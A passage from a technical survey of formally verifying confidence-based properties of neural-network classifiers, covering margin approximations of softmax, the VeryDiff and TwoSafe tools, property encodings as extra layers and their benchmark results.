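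The two methods are more alike than this comparison suggests, because a threshold on the surrogate confidence is also a threshold on the smallest margin. Ignoring the sigmoid error, the uniform error for ten classes lowers a threshold of 0.99 to 0.49, which corresponds to a margin of 2.16, while the polytope requires 4.60. The two regions have the same shape, but the surrogate's is much larger. The smaller shift calculated earlier, which uses the error at τ, would give the same region as the polytope apart from the sigmoid error.

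The difference comes from the choice between the two sigmoid bounds on p_i. Athavale and colleagues built their surrogate from the lower bound, sigmoid(m_i - log(n - 1)), where m_i is the smallest margin, and had to lower the threshold to compensate. The upper bound, sigmoid(m_i), requires no change to the threshold, and solving sigmoid(m_i) ≥ τ for m_i gives the polytope directly.

### Conditions and requirements

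Replacing a confidence threshold with the polytope is sound when the threshold is in a property's condition, but not when it is in the requirement. For example, with ten classes, a margin of 2.20 does not prove a confidence of 0.9, because the actual confidence could be 0.5.

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, derive a separate margin for each use. For a requirement, the lower sigmoid bound applies. If every margin is at least M, it guarantees a confidence of at least τ when

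M ≥ log(n - 1) + log(τ / (1 - τ)).

A requirement therefore needs an extra margin of log(n - 1), which is 2.20 for ten classes and 4.60 for a hundred. The resulting region leaves out some inputs that meet the requirement, and the tool may report those as violations.

Suppose a user of a ten-class network tolerates misclassifications with a confidence below 80%. Only a misclassification with a confidence of at least 80% is then a violation, and the tool looks for a wrong class whose logit exceeds every other logit by at least log 4, or about 1.39. A counterexample it returns can have an actual confidence of only 31%, if the other nine logits are all exactly log 4 lower.

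Suppose the user requires a confidence of at least 30% in the correct class. The tool then requires a margin of log 9 + log(3/7), or about 1.35. It can reject an input with a confidence of up to 79% if the margin over one other class is just under 1.35 and the rest have almost no probability.

The two margins are nearly the same, although one corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80% and the other to 30%. With ten classes, a smallest margin of 1.39 is compatible with any confidence from 31% to 80%, and a tool that uses only this margin cannot narrow the range.

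In an appendix, Afzal and colleagues compare their approximation with the earlier surrogate. What they call their lower bound simplifies to τ, so they are comparing a number chosen by the user with a bound for one particular input. This does not establish which approximation is tighter.

### Sharper linear constraints

Geometry explains why the two uses differ. In terms of the margins m_j = z_i - z_j, class i has a probability of at least τ exactly when

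sum over j ≠ i of exp(-m_j) ≤ (1 - τ) / τ.

The high-confidence region is convex because the left-hand side is a convex function of the margins.

The set of margins that give a confidence below the required threshold is not convex. With three classes, the margins (0, 10) and (10, 0) both give a confidence of 0.50, but their midpoint, (5, 5), gives 0.99. No single list of linear inequalities can therefore describe the region that a search for low-confidence inputs has to cover. The tool divides this region into n - 1 overlapping parts, one for each class whose margin might be too small.

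Convexity also means that a tool can tighten the polytope with more linear inequalities. The following constraint is a calculation and does not appear in either paper. The average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average. If a is the average of the n - 1 margins, then (n - 1)·exp(-a) is at most the sum above, and therefore

a ≥ log(n - 1) + log(τ / (1 - τ)).

For the confidence to reach τ with K classes, every margin must be at least log(τ/(1 - τ)), and the average margin must be at least log((K - 1)τ/(1 - τ)), the larger value that is sufficient when every margin reaches it. With three classes and τ = 0.9, each margin must be at least 2.20 and their average at least 2.89. Adding the condition on the average raises the lowest confidence in the region from 0.82 to 0.88.

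With ten classes, the extra constraint raises the minimum confidence only from 0.50 to 0.53, because one class with a very low logit can raise the average margin while the other eight stay close to the top logit. In that worst case, the low class has a margin of about 22. If the network's margins never exceed 10, the minimum is 0.60.

The same argument shows that the average margin over any k other classes must be at least log k + log(τ/(1 - τ)). For ten classes and τ = 0.9, applying this bound to all 36 pairs of other classes raises the minimum confidence to 0.67. Each added inequality makes the verifier's linear programs slightly larger.

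To guarantee a confidence of at least τ, the exponentials of the negated margins may add up to at most (1 - τ)/τ. The formula of Afzal and colleagues gives every class an equal share of this total, but unequal shares are also sound. In the three-class box from the running example, the margins of class 1 over classes 2 and 3 are at least 1 and 2, and the claim is a confidence of at least 0.6. Equal shares require both margins to be at least 1.10, so the proof fails because the bound for class 2 is only 1. If class 2 gets 70% of the total and class 3 gets 30%, the required margins are 0.76 and 1.61. The box satisfies both, which proves the claim with linear constraints alone.

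### Equivalence where the original network is confident

Teuber and colleagues developed the margin polytope to check networks after pruning, which removes neurons or weights to make a network smaller and faster. Ideally, a proof would show that pruning changes none of the network's decisions.

One existing property requires the two networks' outputs to differ by no more than a fixed amount, but even a small difference can reverse a close decision, so the networks may still predict different classes. Another, called Top-1 equivalence, requires both networks to predict the same class for every input in a region. Pruning almost always changes some decisions near a boundary, so this property typically fails on large regions, and earlier work proved it only for small neighborhoods of given inputs.

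The new property requires the two networks to predict the same class only where the original network's confidence is at least τ. The pruned network's confidence can take any value. Users have to trust the original network's confidence, but they already rely on that network as the reference.

To check the property, VeryDiff uses its bounds on the two networks' outputs and on the difference between them. It solves a linear program for every pair of classes k and j:

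- The original network's logit for class k must lead every other logit by at least log(τ/(1 - τ)).
- The two networks' outputs must be consistent with the computed difference.
- Under these constraints, the program maximizes the pruned network's logit for class j minus its logit for class k.

If no program's maximum is above zero, no confident decision changes and the property holds. Five classes require 20 such programs. With a margin of 0, the same programs check Top-1 equivalence, so adding the confidence threshold changes only one constant. If a program returns a positive maximum, the tool runs both networks on the corresponding input to check whether the violation is real. If it is not, the tool splits the input region in half and tries again. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because splitting does not guarantee an answer.

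The margin also makes the computed difference more useful. Suppose pruning changes the margin between any two classes by at most 2. An input with an original margin of 2.20 still has a margin of at least 0.20 after pruning and keeps its class, so the difference alone proves the property for τ = 0.9. Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs whose original margin is zero, and for those, a bound of 2 does not rule out a change of class. In the experiments, tracking the difference slightly reduced the number of Top-1 proofs, from 1,433 to 1,401 on one set of digit classifiers, because the extra computation left less time for splitting.

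*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) later built on VeryDiff with TwoSafe, a tool that compares pairs of inputs to a single network.

### Pruned networks for particle physics

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces more data than it can store, so a first filter on custom hardware has to select events under strict time limits. Small neural networks could help by classifying particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks, with two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons, to sort jets into five classes. They then made 40 pruned networks by removing 10% to 50% of the neurons and training what remained for either a tenth of an epoch (a pass through the training data) or a full one.

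They tested each of these on five input regions, extending from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations in every input, and at eight thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999. This made 1,600 queries, each with a ten-minute limit.

VeryDiff found a real counterexample in 1,427 of them. Many of these violations are unsurprising, since the original networks were about 75% accurate and some pruned ones had dropped to around 35%. VeryDiff proved the property in 77 queries and α,β-CROWN in 18. On the queries that both proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of about 325.

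Teuber and colleagues also gave α,β-CROWN the condition as linear constraints, in an additional layer, so VeryDiff's lead does not measure the quality of the softmax approximation. The lead does not come mainly from tracking the difference between the networks either, because VeryDiff still proved 73 queries without that feature. Other possible explanations include how VeryDiff splits the input region and the hardware, since every tool ran on a single processor thread.

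Difference tracking helped with individual queries at useful thresholds. For one network with 10% of its neurons removed, VeryDiff proved the property at τ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without difference tracking, it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits. The benefit shrank as τ approached 1, where the property covers few inputs. The three queries that VeryDiff proved only without difference tracking all had a threshold of 0.9999999.

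The spurious counterexamples measure the effect of the margin polytope's imprecision more directly. In 62 queries, the first counterexample VeryDiff found was spurious, because the original network's real confidence at that input was below τ. Further search found a real counterexample in 52 of these queries and only spurious ones in the other ten. In the remaining 1,375 queries with a real counterexample, the first one found was real. The approximation therefore rarely changed the outcome on these networks, even though it admits confidences down to 0.69 with five classes and τ = 0.9.

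A second experiment used networks that distinguish two varieties of rice, for which the margin is exact. VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 queries (37%) about networks that were only pruned and 347 of 1,152 (30%) about networks that were also trained further, compared with 5% for particle jets. However, the two sets differ in several ways besides the number of classes, and the retrained rice networks remained almost as accurate as the originals.

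### Properties that combine confidence and class

Afzal and colleagues apply margins to single networks and to small changes in a given image. They define a grammar for building properties by joining simple parts with "and" and "or". Each part is either a linear inequality between logits or a comparison of one class's confidence with a fixed number. A tool can then replace each comparison with the margin for its direction (above or below the number), which leaves only linear inequalities.

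Relaxed robustness allows a changed image to receive a different class as long as the network's confidence in that class stays below τ. In one example, a network classified a picture of a horse correctly with 86% confidence and classified a slightly altered copy as a deer with 24% confidence. The network fails ordinary local robustness on this picture, but it passes the relaxed version at τ = 0.8 because the verifier proved that no misclassification within the allowed change reaches 80% confidence.

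Strong robustness instead requires that, if the network is confident about the original image, every altered copy keep both its class and a minimum confidence. One network classified an image as a ship with 96% confidence and an altered copy as a ship with only 22%. The network is robust in the ordinary sense, but it fails strong robustness for any minimum above 22%.

Smoothness requires the confidence in the original class to stay within a given distance of its original value. The tool can compute that value beforehand, so the property becomes a fixed lower limit and a fixed upper limit on the confidence, and each limit needs its own margin.

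The grammar also covers properties that don't involve confidence, such as top-k robustness, which requires the k highest-scoring classes to remain the same set. If the top two classes for a handwritten 7 are 7 and 9, and a small change to the image puts 9 ahead of 7, the image fails ordinary robustness but passes top-2 robustness. A relaxed version accepts any k up to a given limit, and an affinity version also requires these classes to belong to a group the user considers similar, such as 4 and 9.

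### Encoding a property as extra layers

Verifiers accept such combinations in principle, but most work best with a simple list of inequalities joined only by "and" or only by "or". *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes the standard way to handle a simple list. An extra linear layer computes differences such as z_1 - z_2 and z_1 - z_3, and a further operation takes their minimum. Class 1 wins if the minimum is positive. To require a margin, the linear layer subtracts it from each difference. For a confidence of 0.9 with three classes, it would subtract 2.89.

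Relaxed robustness needs both "and" and "or". With three classes and an original image of class 1, a violation means that

- class 2 leads both other classes by at least log(τ/(1 - τ)), or
- class 3 leads both other classes by at least log(τ/(1 - τ)).

Afzal and colleagues turn such a formula into ReLU neurons, extending an idea from the proof that verification is NP-complete. An "and" of conditions v ≤ 0 becomes a sum of ReLU(v) terms, which is zero exactly when every condition holds. For "or", they need the opposite convention, in which a positive value means true, so they subtract the result of each "and" from a small constant before passing it on.

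The constants depend on a small number η. A condition v ≤ 0 inside an "and" first becomes η - v, which is at least η when the condition holds. An "and" of k parts subtracts each part from η·(1 + 1/k), applies ReLU and adds up the results. If every part is true, the sum is at most η. An "or" does the same with 2η in place of η·(1 + 1/k), and its sum is at least η if any part is true.

With τ = 0.9, a rounded margin of 2.2, η = 0.2 and the logits (0, 3, 0), class 2 leads both other classes by 3, so these logits are a violation.

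1. For class 2, both conditions have v = 2.2 - 3 = -0.8, and η - v is 1.0.
2. The "and" computes ReLU(0.3 - 1.0) twice, which gives a sum of 0.
3. For class 3, v is 2.2 and 5.2, so η - v is -2.0 and -5.0. The "and" gives 2.3 + 5.3 = 7.6.
4. The "or" computes ReLU(0.4 - 0) + ReLU(0.4 - 7.6) = 0.4.

The final output is above 0.2, which indicates a violation. For the logits (3, 0, 0), both "and" sums are 7.6 and the output is 0. The verifier only has to prove that this output always stays below η.

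The encoding never misses a violation, but it can signal one when a condition narrowly fails. If class 2 leads class 1 by 3 and class 3 by 2.15, the output is 0.25, although the second lead is below 2.2. For formulas of this kind, Afzal and colleagues prove that no condition fails by more than 2η. They used η = 0.0001 and observed no counterexamples with such an error.

The number of added neurons grows in proportion to the length of the formula, and the number of added layers is at most the depth to which "and" and "or" alternate. The three-class example takes six ReLU neurons. For ten classes, relaxed robustness involves nine wrong classes with nine inequalities each, which takes 90 neurons. The formula grows with the square of the number of classes, so a thousand classes would take about a million neurons.

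### Results on image classifiers

Afzal and colleagues tested 458 combinations of networks and images from the annual verification competition with different properties and thresholds, which gave 8,870 benchmarks. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. The largest network has 138 million parameters.

On MNIST, Marabou was faster with the extra layers than with a direct encoding of the same properties, and α,β-CROWN with the layers outperformed both Marabou versions. The comparison covers only MNIST because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger networks.

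For relaxed robustness, raising the confidence threshold τ generally turned violations and timeouts into proofs, because fewer misclassifications count as violations and the search space shrinks. On the traffic-sign networks, however, the verifier found counterexamples for 42 of 45 benchmarks and timed out on the other three at every threshold up to 98%. In one counterexample, a network classified an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence.

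Top-k properties were harder to prove. On CIFAR-10, with k = 2, the results were:

| Property | Proved | Violated | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness | 72.1% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| Top-2 | 45.2% | 13.5% | 41.3% |
| Top-2, relaxed | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |
| Top-2, affinity | 53.1% | 9.5% | 37.4% |

Any image that passes ordinary robustness also passes the relaxed and affinity versions, since both allow k = 1. At least 72.1% of the benchmarks therefore satisfy them, and the figures are lower only because the tool did not finish some proofs. Afzal and colleagues suspect that the nested "and" and "or" in these properties prevented it from finishing.

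Almost all the MNIST benchmarks for smoothness failed, but this may be due more to the approximation than to the networks. The approximation translates an upper limit below 50% on a class's confidence into a negative margin, which requires another class to outscore it. The paper reports the confidence for two original MNIST images, 23.56% and 23.18%. With tolerances of 5, 10 and 25 percentage points, their upper limits are below 50%, and the unaltered images already violate the linear condition. Unless the tool recomputed each counterexample with the real softmax, these failures do not show that confidence changes sharply.

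The confidences are probably low because these networks produce scores close to 0 and 1 instead of ordinary logits. Softmax gives a confidence of 23.2% when one of ten logits is 1 and the rest are 0. Margins of about 1 are below the 1.39 that a threshold of 80% implies, which would explain why no relaxed MNIST query timed out at thresholds above 80%.

The 138-million-parameter network had 18 benchmarks, which checked only for confusion with one chosen class. Many needed more than the graphics card's 32 GB of memory, so Afzal and colleagues ran them on a CPU. With no confidence threshold, the verifier proved six, refuted one and timed out on the other 11, which also timed out at every threshold. The refuted benchmark timed out at thresholds of 60% and 80% and was proved at 90% and 95%.

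## Verifying pairs of inputs with differential zonotopes

VeryDiff compares two networks on the same input. In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues, now including Samuel Teuber from the VeryDiff team, adapted its method to confidence-based global robustness, which compares two inputs to the same network. Their new tool, TwoSafe, uses sets called zonotopes instead of their 2024 tool's search through ReLU cases, and margins between logits instead of that tool's 35-segment softmax approximation.

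### Pushing a zonotope through a ReLU layer

A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and a list of directions. Each direction has a weight that can take any value from -1 to 1, and every choice of weights gives one point. For the small network used earlier, with output ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(x_1 - x_2) and inputs between 0 and 1, the input region is

- x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5·a_1
- x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5·a_2

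A weighted sum of such expressions has the same form, so the linear part of a layer introduces no error. The first hidden neuron receives 1 + 0.5·a_1 + 0.5·a_2, which ranges from 0 to 2, and the second receives 0.5·a_1 - 0.5·a_2, which ranges from -1 to 1. The expressions share a_1 and a_2, so the zonotope also records how the two neurons vary together.

The ReLU step depends on the range of the neuron's input v. If v is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if v is never positive, the output is 0. If v ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the neuron is unstable, and a zonotope cannot represent the output exactly. For this case, Teuber and colleagues use the slope λ = u/(u - l). Over this range, ReLU(v) lies between λ·v and λ·v - λ·l. The new expression is the middle of this band plus a new direction, with its own weight g, that covers half the band's width on either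 side.

For the second neuron, λ is 0.5 and the output is 0.25 + 0.25·a_1 - 0.25·a_2 + 0.25·g. Adding the first neuron gives 1.25 + 0.75·a_1 + 0.25·a_2 + 0.25·g, which ranges from 0 to 2.5, as with the narrower band earlier. Every unstable neuron adds one direction, so the zonotopes grow through the network.

### Tracking the difference between two runs

Suppose two copies of this network receive the same input. Their outputs are identical, but each copy's zonotope has its own new direction for the unstable neuron, with weights g and g'. Subtracting one zonotope from the other cancels everything except 0.25·g - 0.25·g', which ranges from -0.5 to 0.5. The subtraction treats the two approximation errors as unrelated, although they come from the same neuron for the same input.

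VeryDiff and TwoSafe avoid this by carrying a third zonotope, the differential zonotope, which bounds the difference between the two runs and changes with them layer by layer. In TwoSafe both runs have the same weights, so the linear part of a layer acts on the difference exactly as it acts on a single run. At a ReLU, the rule depends on the two inputs:

- If both are always positive, the difference stays the same.
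- If both are always negative, the difference becomes 0.
- If one is always negative, the difference is the other neuron's output, up to its sign.
- If at least one is unstable and neither is always negative, the tool has to approximate the new difference.

When both are unstable, the approximation can still be tight, because ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. If the difference d before the ReLU ranges from -r to r, the rule bounds the difference after it between d/2 - r/2 and d/2 + r/2. The new difference therefore stays between -r and r, however wide the two runs' ranges are. For two copies with the same input, r is 0 and the difference remains 0.

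Teuber and colleagues measured the effect of difference tracking by switching it off in VeryDiff. The task was to prove that pruning 5% of a digit classifier's neurons changes no output by more than 1. VeryDiff proved 352 of 701 queries with tracking and only 23 without it. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, tracking made almost no difference, as VeryDiff proved 150 queries with it and 149 without it.

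### Encoding two nearby inputs

VeryDiff starts with a difference of zero because both networks receive the same input. TwoSafe needs starting expressions for two inputs, x and y, that can differ by up to ε. Athavale and colleagues explain their choice with a single input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. The obvious encodings all have a flaw:

| x | y | Difference x - y | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5·a | 0.5 + 0.5·a | 0.1·b | x and y are always equal, so pairs such as 0 and 0.1 are missing |
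| 0.5 + 0.5·a | 0.5 + 0.5·b | 0.5·a - 0.5·b | The difference ranges from -1 to 1, ten times too wide |
| 0.5 + 0.5·a | 0.5 + 0.5·b | 0.1·c | The difference has no connection to x or y, which loosens later bounds |
| 0.5 + 0.5·a | 0.5 + 0.5·a + 0.1·b | -0.1·b | y ranges from -0.1 to 1.1, outside the allowed inputs |
| 0.5 + 0.4·a | 0.5 + 0.4·a + 0.1·b | -0.1·b | x ranges only from 0.1 to 0.9 |

The encodings in the first and last rows are unsound because they leave out allowed pairs. The others are sound but imprecise. TwoSafe instead splits ε in half and gives each run its own direction for one half:

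- x = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·b
- y = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·c
- x - y = 0.05·b - 0.05·c

The shared weight a selects a point between 0.05 and 0.95, and each run's input can be up to 0.05 away from it. So both inputs stay between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Conversely, every allowed pair has a shared point within 0.05 of both inputs. For x = 0 and y = 0.1, that point is 0.05. Athavale and colleagues call this encoding a differential halo zonotope, after the halo of reachable values around each shared point. They used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that it contains exactly the allowed pairs. For a network with several inputs, each input gets its own three directions.

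Some ReLU rules combine the runs with their difference, so the connection between them improves precision later. For instance, the difference minus half of x ranges from -0.6 to 0.1 with the encoding in the third row, but only from -0.55 to 0.05 with the halo encoding. The gain increases with ε.

Applying these rules to the small network gives a sense of the overall effect. If each input can change by 0.1, the real output can change by at most 0.2. The differential zonotope gives a limit of 0.3, while subtracting the two runs' zonotopes gives 0.7. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

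### Splitting directions instead of input ranges

When the bounds are too loose for a proof, VeryDiff cuts an input's range in half and checks each half separately. Doing this to both runs at once would be unsound for pairs, because the two inputs can lie in different halves. If the cut is at 0.5, for example, neither check includes the pair 0.48 and 0.53, so the tool would miss any change of class between them.

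TwoSafe therefore cuts the range of a direction's weight. If it cuts the range of a at 0, one part contains pairs with both inputs between 0 and 0.55, and the other contains pairs with both between 0.45 and 1. Every allowed pair is in at least one part, and some are in both, such as 0.48 and 0.53, with 0.5 as their shared point.

The tool can also cut the smaller directions. Restricting b to negative values barely narrows the range of x but reduces the range of the difference from [-0.1, 0.1] to [-0.1, 0.05]. TwoSafe decides where to cut by estimating how strongly each direction influences the output bounds. It scales these estimates because the shared directions are usually much longer than the ones for ε.

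### One linear program for each pair of classes

After the last layer, TwoSafe has a zonotope for each run's logits and one for their difference. For every pair of different classes j and k, it checks whether the first run could confidently choose j while the second chooses k. The unknowns of this linear program are the weights of all the directions, each between -1 and 1, and it has three groups of constraints:

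- In the first run, class j leads every other class by at least log(τ_1/(1 - τ_1)).
- In the second run, class k leads every other class by at least log(τ_2/(1 - τ_2)).
- The first run's logits minus the second run's logits equal the value of the differential zonotope.

The margins are the same as VeryDiff's and are sound here because the property's condition includes both thresholds. If none of the programs has a solution, the property holds for every pair of inputs in the zonotope.

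The original, one-sided property has a threshold only for the first input. For this property, TwoSafe sets τ_2 to 0.5, which makes the second margin zero. The second constraint then requires only that class k have the highest score, at any confidence.

To save time, the tool first solves a smaller program without the second group of constraints and builds the full one only if the smaller one does not rule out a violation. As in VeryDiff, the tool checks any violation it finds on the real network and splits again if the violation is spurious.

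### Requiring confidence in both inputs

The original property forbids any change of class near a confident input, even if the network is unsure about the changed input. Athavale and colleagues consider this too strict for many uses and add a symmetric version. For every pair of inputs x and y within ε of each other,

if the confidence on x and the confidence on y are both above τ, then x and y have the same class.

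Their example is again the network with logits x and 0, whose confidence exceeds 0.75 only when |x| is more than about 1.10. At τ = 0.75, two confident inputs in different classes are therefore at least about 2.20 apart, so the network satisfies the symmetric property for ε = 1.5. It fails the original property because the inputs 1.1 and -0.4 are 1.5 apart and in different classes, with confidence just above 0.75 at 1.1 and about 0.60 at -0.4.

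The right version depends on what a system does with low-confidence outputs. Athavale and colleagues describe a network that recognises a dog with 95% confidence but classifies a slightly altered picture as a cat with 60% confidence. If the system rejects every output below 80%, perhaps by asking a person to decide, it never acts on the wrong answer, and the symmetric property is enough. If it acts on every output, it needs the original property. Under either version, a small change can still lower an accepted answer's confidence enough for the system to reject it.

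If a network satisfies the original property at some threshold τ, it also satisfies the symmetric property at τ and at every higher threshold. Any pair of inputs that violates the symmetric property also violates the original one.

### Results on four networks

Athavale and colleagues compared TwoSafe with their 2024 tool, which they extended to the symmetric property, on four networks:

| Network | Task | Inputs | ReLU neurons | Classes |
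|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Predict who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| LHC | Classify particle jets | 16 | 80 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 5 | 300 | 5 |
| HAR | Recognise a person's activity from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 6 |

For HAR, the proofs cover the entire normalised input space, where every input ranges from -1 to 1. For ACAS Xu, they cover a much smaller box, where two inputs have ranges of width 1 and the other three have ranges of width 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05.

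Each run had a two-hour limit on a machine with 32 GB of memory. "Spurious" in the table means a spurious counterexample.

| Network | ε | τ | Original, TwoSafe | Original, 2024 tool | Symmetric, TwoSafe | Symmetric, 2024 tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.3 s | Proved, 2.2 s | Proved, 2.0 s | Proved, 2.0 s |
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.5 s | Proved, 2.0 s | Proved, 2.0 s | Proved, 2.3 s |
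| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Spurious | Timeout | Spurious |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Spurious | Timeout | Spurious |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Spurious | Proved, 58 s | Spurious |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Spurious | Proved, 38 s | Spurious |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.4 s | Timeout | Proved, 5.4 s | Timeout |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Timeout | Proved, 6,914 s | Spurious |
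| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 s | Timeout | Proved, 6,355 s | Spurious |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Timeout | Proved, 146 s | Timeout |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 (five runs) | Proved, 1.4 to 2.4 s | Out of memory | Proved, 6 to 12 s | Out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Violated, 11 s | Out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Timeout | Out of memory |
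| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Out of memory | Timeout | Out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Out of memory | Proved, 11 s | Out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.5 s | Out of memory | Proved, 7.2 s | Out of memory |

TwoSafe proved the original property in 12 of 20 runs and the symmetric one in 15. The 2024 tool proved only the Law cases. The violation on HAR at τ = 0.6 also settles one of the unanswered runs, in which TwoSafe ran out of memory while checking the original property. The network confidently assigns two nearby inputs to different classes, so it fails that property too.

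HAR has the most neurons, but none of its proofs needed splits. Its training penalised large weights, which tends to make networks easier to verify. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers, so approximation errors can build up over more layers.

TwoSafe proved the property in five of the ten cases with spurious counterexamples, so no real violation exists there. In the other five cases TwoSafe timed out, so the network may still violate the property at some other pair of inputs.

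Athavale and colleagues blame these false alarms on the 2024 tool's softmax approximation. They put its error at up to 0.40 for five classes, but their 2024 formula gives about 0.34. The error would reach 0.40 only if the sigmoid segments were more than six times less accurate than the ones they described. They also write that the error grows linearly with the number of classes, which is impossible because it can never exceed 1. Even an error of 0.34 lowers a threshold of 0.9 to 0.56, which could still cause many false alarms.

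The comparison does not show how much of TwoSafe's lead comes from difference tracking. TwoSafe also approximates softmax and handles ReLU differently, and the paper reports no runs that vary only one of these. On the two-class Law network, where both softmax approximations are nearly exact, the two tools were within a second of each other.

### How τ and ε affect running time

Athavale and colleagues explain that a higher threshold τ excludes more inputs and leaves less to prove. On ACAS Xu, verifying the original property took 182 seconds at τ = 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and timed out at 0.6.

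The linear programs suggest a more specific explanation. For the original property, the first run must put class j ahead of class k by log(τ/(1 - τ)), and the second run must put k level with or ahead of j. The difference between the two logits therefore has to change by at least log(τ/(1 - τ)). For the symmetric property it has to change by twice as much, because k must also lead by the full margin. If the differential zonotope rules out a change of this size, the proof is complete. The smallest changes that a violation requires are:

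| τ | Original | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 9.19 |

These calculated values fit the results well. On ACAS Xu, TwoSafe timed out when a violation required a change of 0.41. As the required change rose from 0.81 to 9.19, the running time fell at every step, from 6,914 seconds to 146, even though the cases in this sequence alternate between the two properties. On LHC, TwoSafe proved every case with a required change of at least 2.20 and none at 1.69 or below.

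A higher threshold saves time by reducing the number of splits. For the symmetric property on ACAS Xu, TwoSafe made 168,798 splits at τ = 0.6 and 2,838 at τ = 0.99, taking about 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per split in both cases. A higher threshold saves little time when a proof needs few or no splits. On HAR with ε = 0.001, the original property took 1.4 seconds at τ = 0.6 and 2.4 seconds at τ = 0.99. The time on LHC increased similarly between τ = 0.9 and τ = 0.99.

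A larger ε has the opposite effect because it lets the two runs drift further apart. Before any splitting, TwoSafe's rules make the bound on the output difference exactly proportional to ε, so when the perturbation is ten times as large, a proof needs a required change about ten times as large. The HAR results fit this pattern. At ε = 0.001, TwoSafe proved even the case with a required change of 0.41, while at ε = 0.01 it proved the cases at 4.39 and above and none at 2.77 or below. The linear programs also use the bounds on each run, so the required change is only a rough guide to which cases TwoSafe can prove.

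### The meaning of ACAS Xu scores

The ACAS Xu proofs have a problem with how they interpret the network's scores. Athavale and colleagues define a network's class as the output with the highest score, and they apply softmax to the scores to get a confidence. But the original ACAS Xu networks recommend the manoeuvre with the lowest score. The paper does not mention this rule or any change of sign to account for it.

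If TwoSafe applied the printed definition to the unmodified networks, its five ACAS Xu proofs concern the manoeuvre with the network's worst score and guarantee nothing about the advice a pilot receives. Reversing the sign of every weight and bias in the last layer would correct this, but the margins would then apply to different manoeuvres, and the results and running times could change. VeryDiff's tests on ACAS Xu networks do not have this problem because they compared the scores, not the class. The paper does acknowledge a separate doubt about ACAS Xu, which is that TwoSafe found no input in the box with a confidence above the thresholds.

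## Bounds that keep the outputs' dependence on one another

TwoSafe tracks how two runs of a network depend on each other. The probabilities within one run also depend on each other, and separate intervals for each probability don't capture this. All the probabilities share a denominator, so one can rise only if at least one other falls. The logits are computed from the same hidden neurons, so they often cannot all reach the ends of their ranges on the same input.

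If the logits vary independently, separate intervals for each probability lose precision only when a property involves several probabilities, such as how far one class's probability exceeds another's or the expected cost of a decision.

### The gap between two probabilities

Suppose we want a lower bound on p_1 - p_2, the lead of class 1 over class 2 in the three-class network. Over the box, p_1 ranges from 0.665 to 0.936 and p_2 from 0.045 to 0.259. Subtracting the largest p_2 from the smallest p_1 gives a lead of at least 0.665 - 0.259 = 0.406.

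No point in the box has such a small lead. The lowest p_1 occurs at the logits (2, 1, 0) and the highest p_2 at (2, 1, -1), so the calculation uses two different values of z_3. The smallest lead in the box is 0.421, at (2, 1, 0), where p_1 is 0.665 and p_2 is 0.245.

The loss is small here because class 3 has little probability. It grows if the third logit can vary more. With z_1 = 1, z_2 = 0 and z_3 anywhere from -3 to 3, separate intervals give a lower bound of -0.151 on p_1 - p_2, while the true minimum is 0.072. Because the bound is negative, it cannot prove that class 1 outranks class 2, although z_1 is always larger than z_2.

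Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 does not help in either case. In the second example, the worst-case endpoints are p_1 = 0.114 and p_2 = 0.265, which leave 0.621 for class 3, well within its interval. The remaining classes can take the leftover probability for any box of logits and any number of classes. Their total probability is at least the leftover at the corner where p_1 is lowest, and at most the leftover at the corner where p_2 is highest, so some combination of values within their intervals makes the sum equal 1.

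*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the constraint does help. Three probabilities lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, the intervals allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But the lower ends add up to 1, so the only possible probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first leads the second by 0.2. These intervals cannot be the exact ones for a box of logits, because softmax reaches both ends of every exact interval somewhere in the box. The constraint can improve a bound on one class's lead over another only when the intervals are wider than necessary.

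### The exact minimum of a weighted sum

The lead p_1 - p_2 is a weighted sum of probabilities,

c_1·p_1 + … + c_n·p_n,

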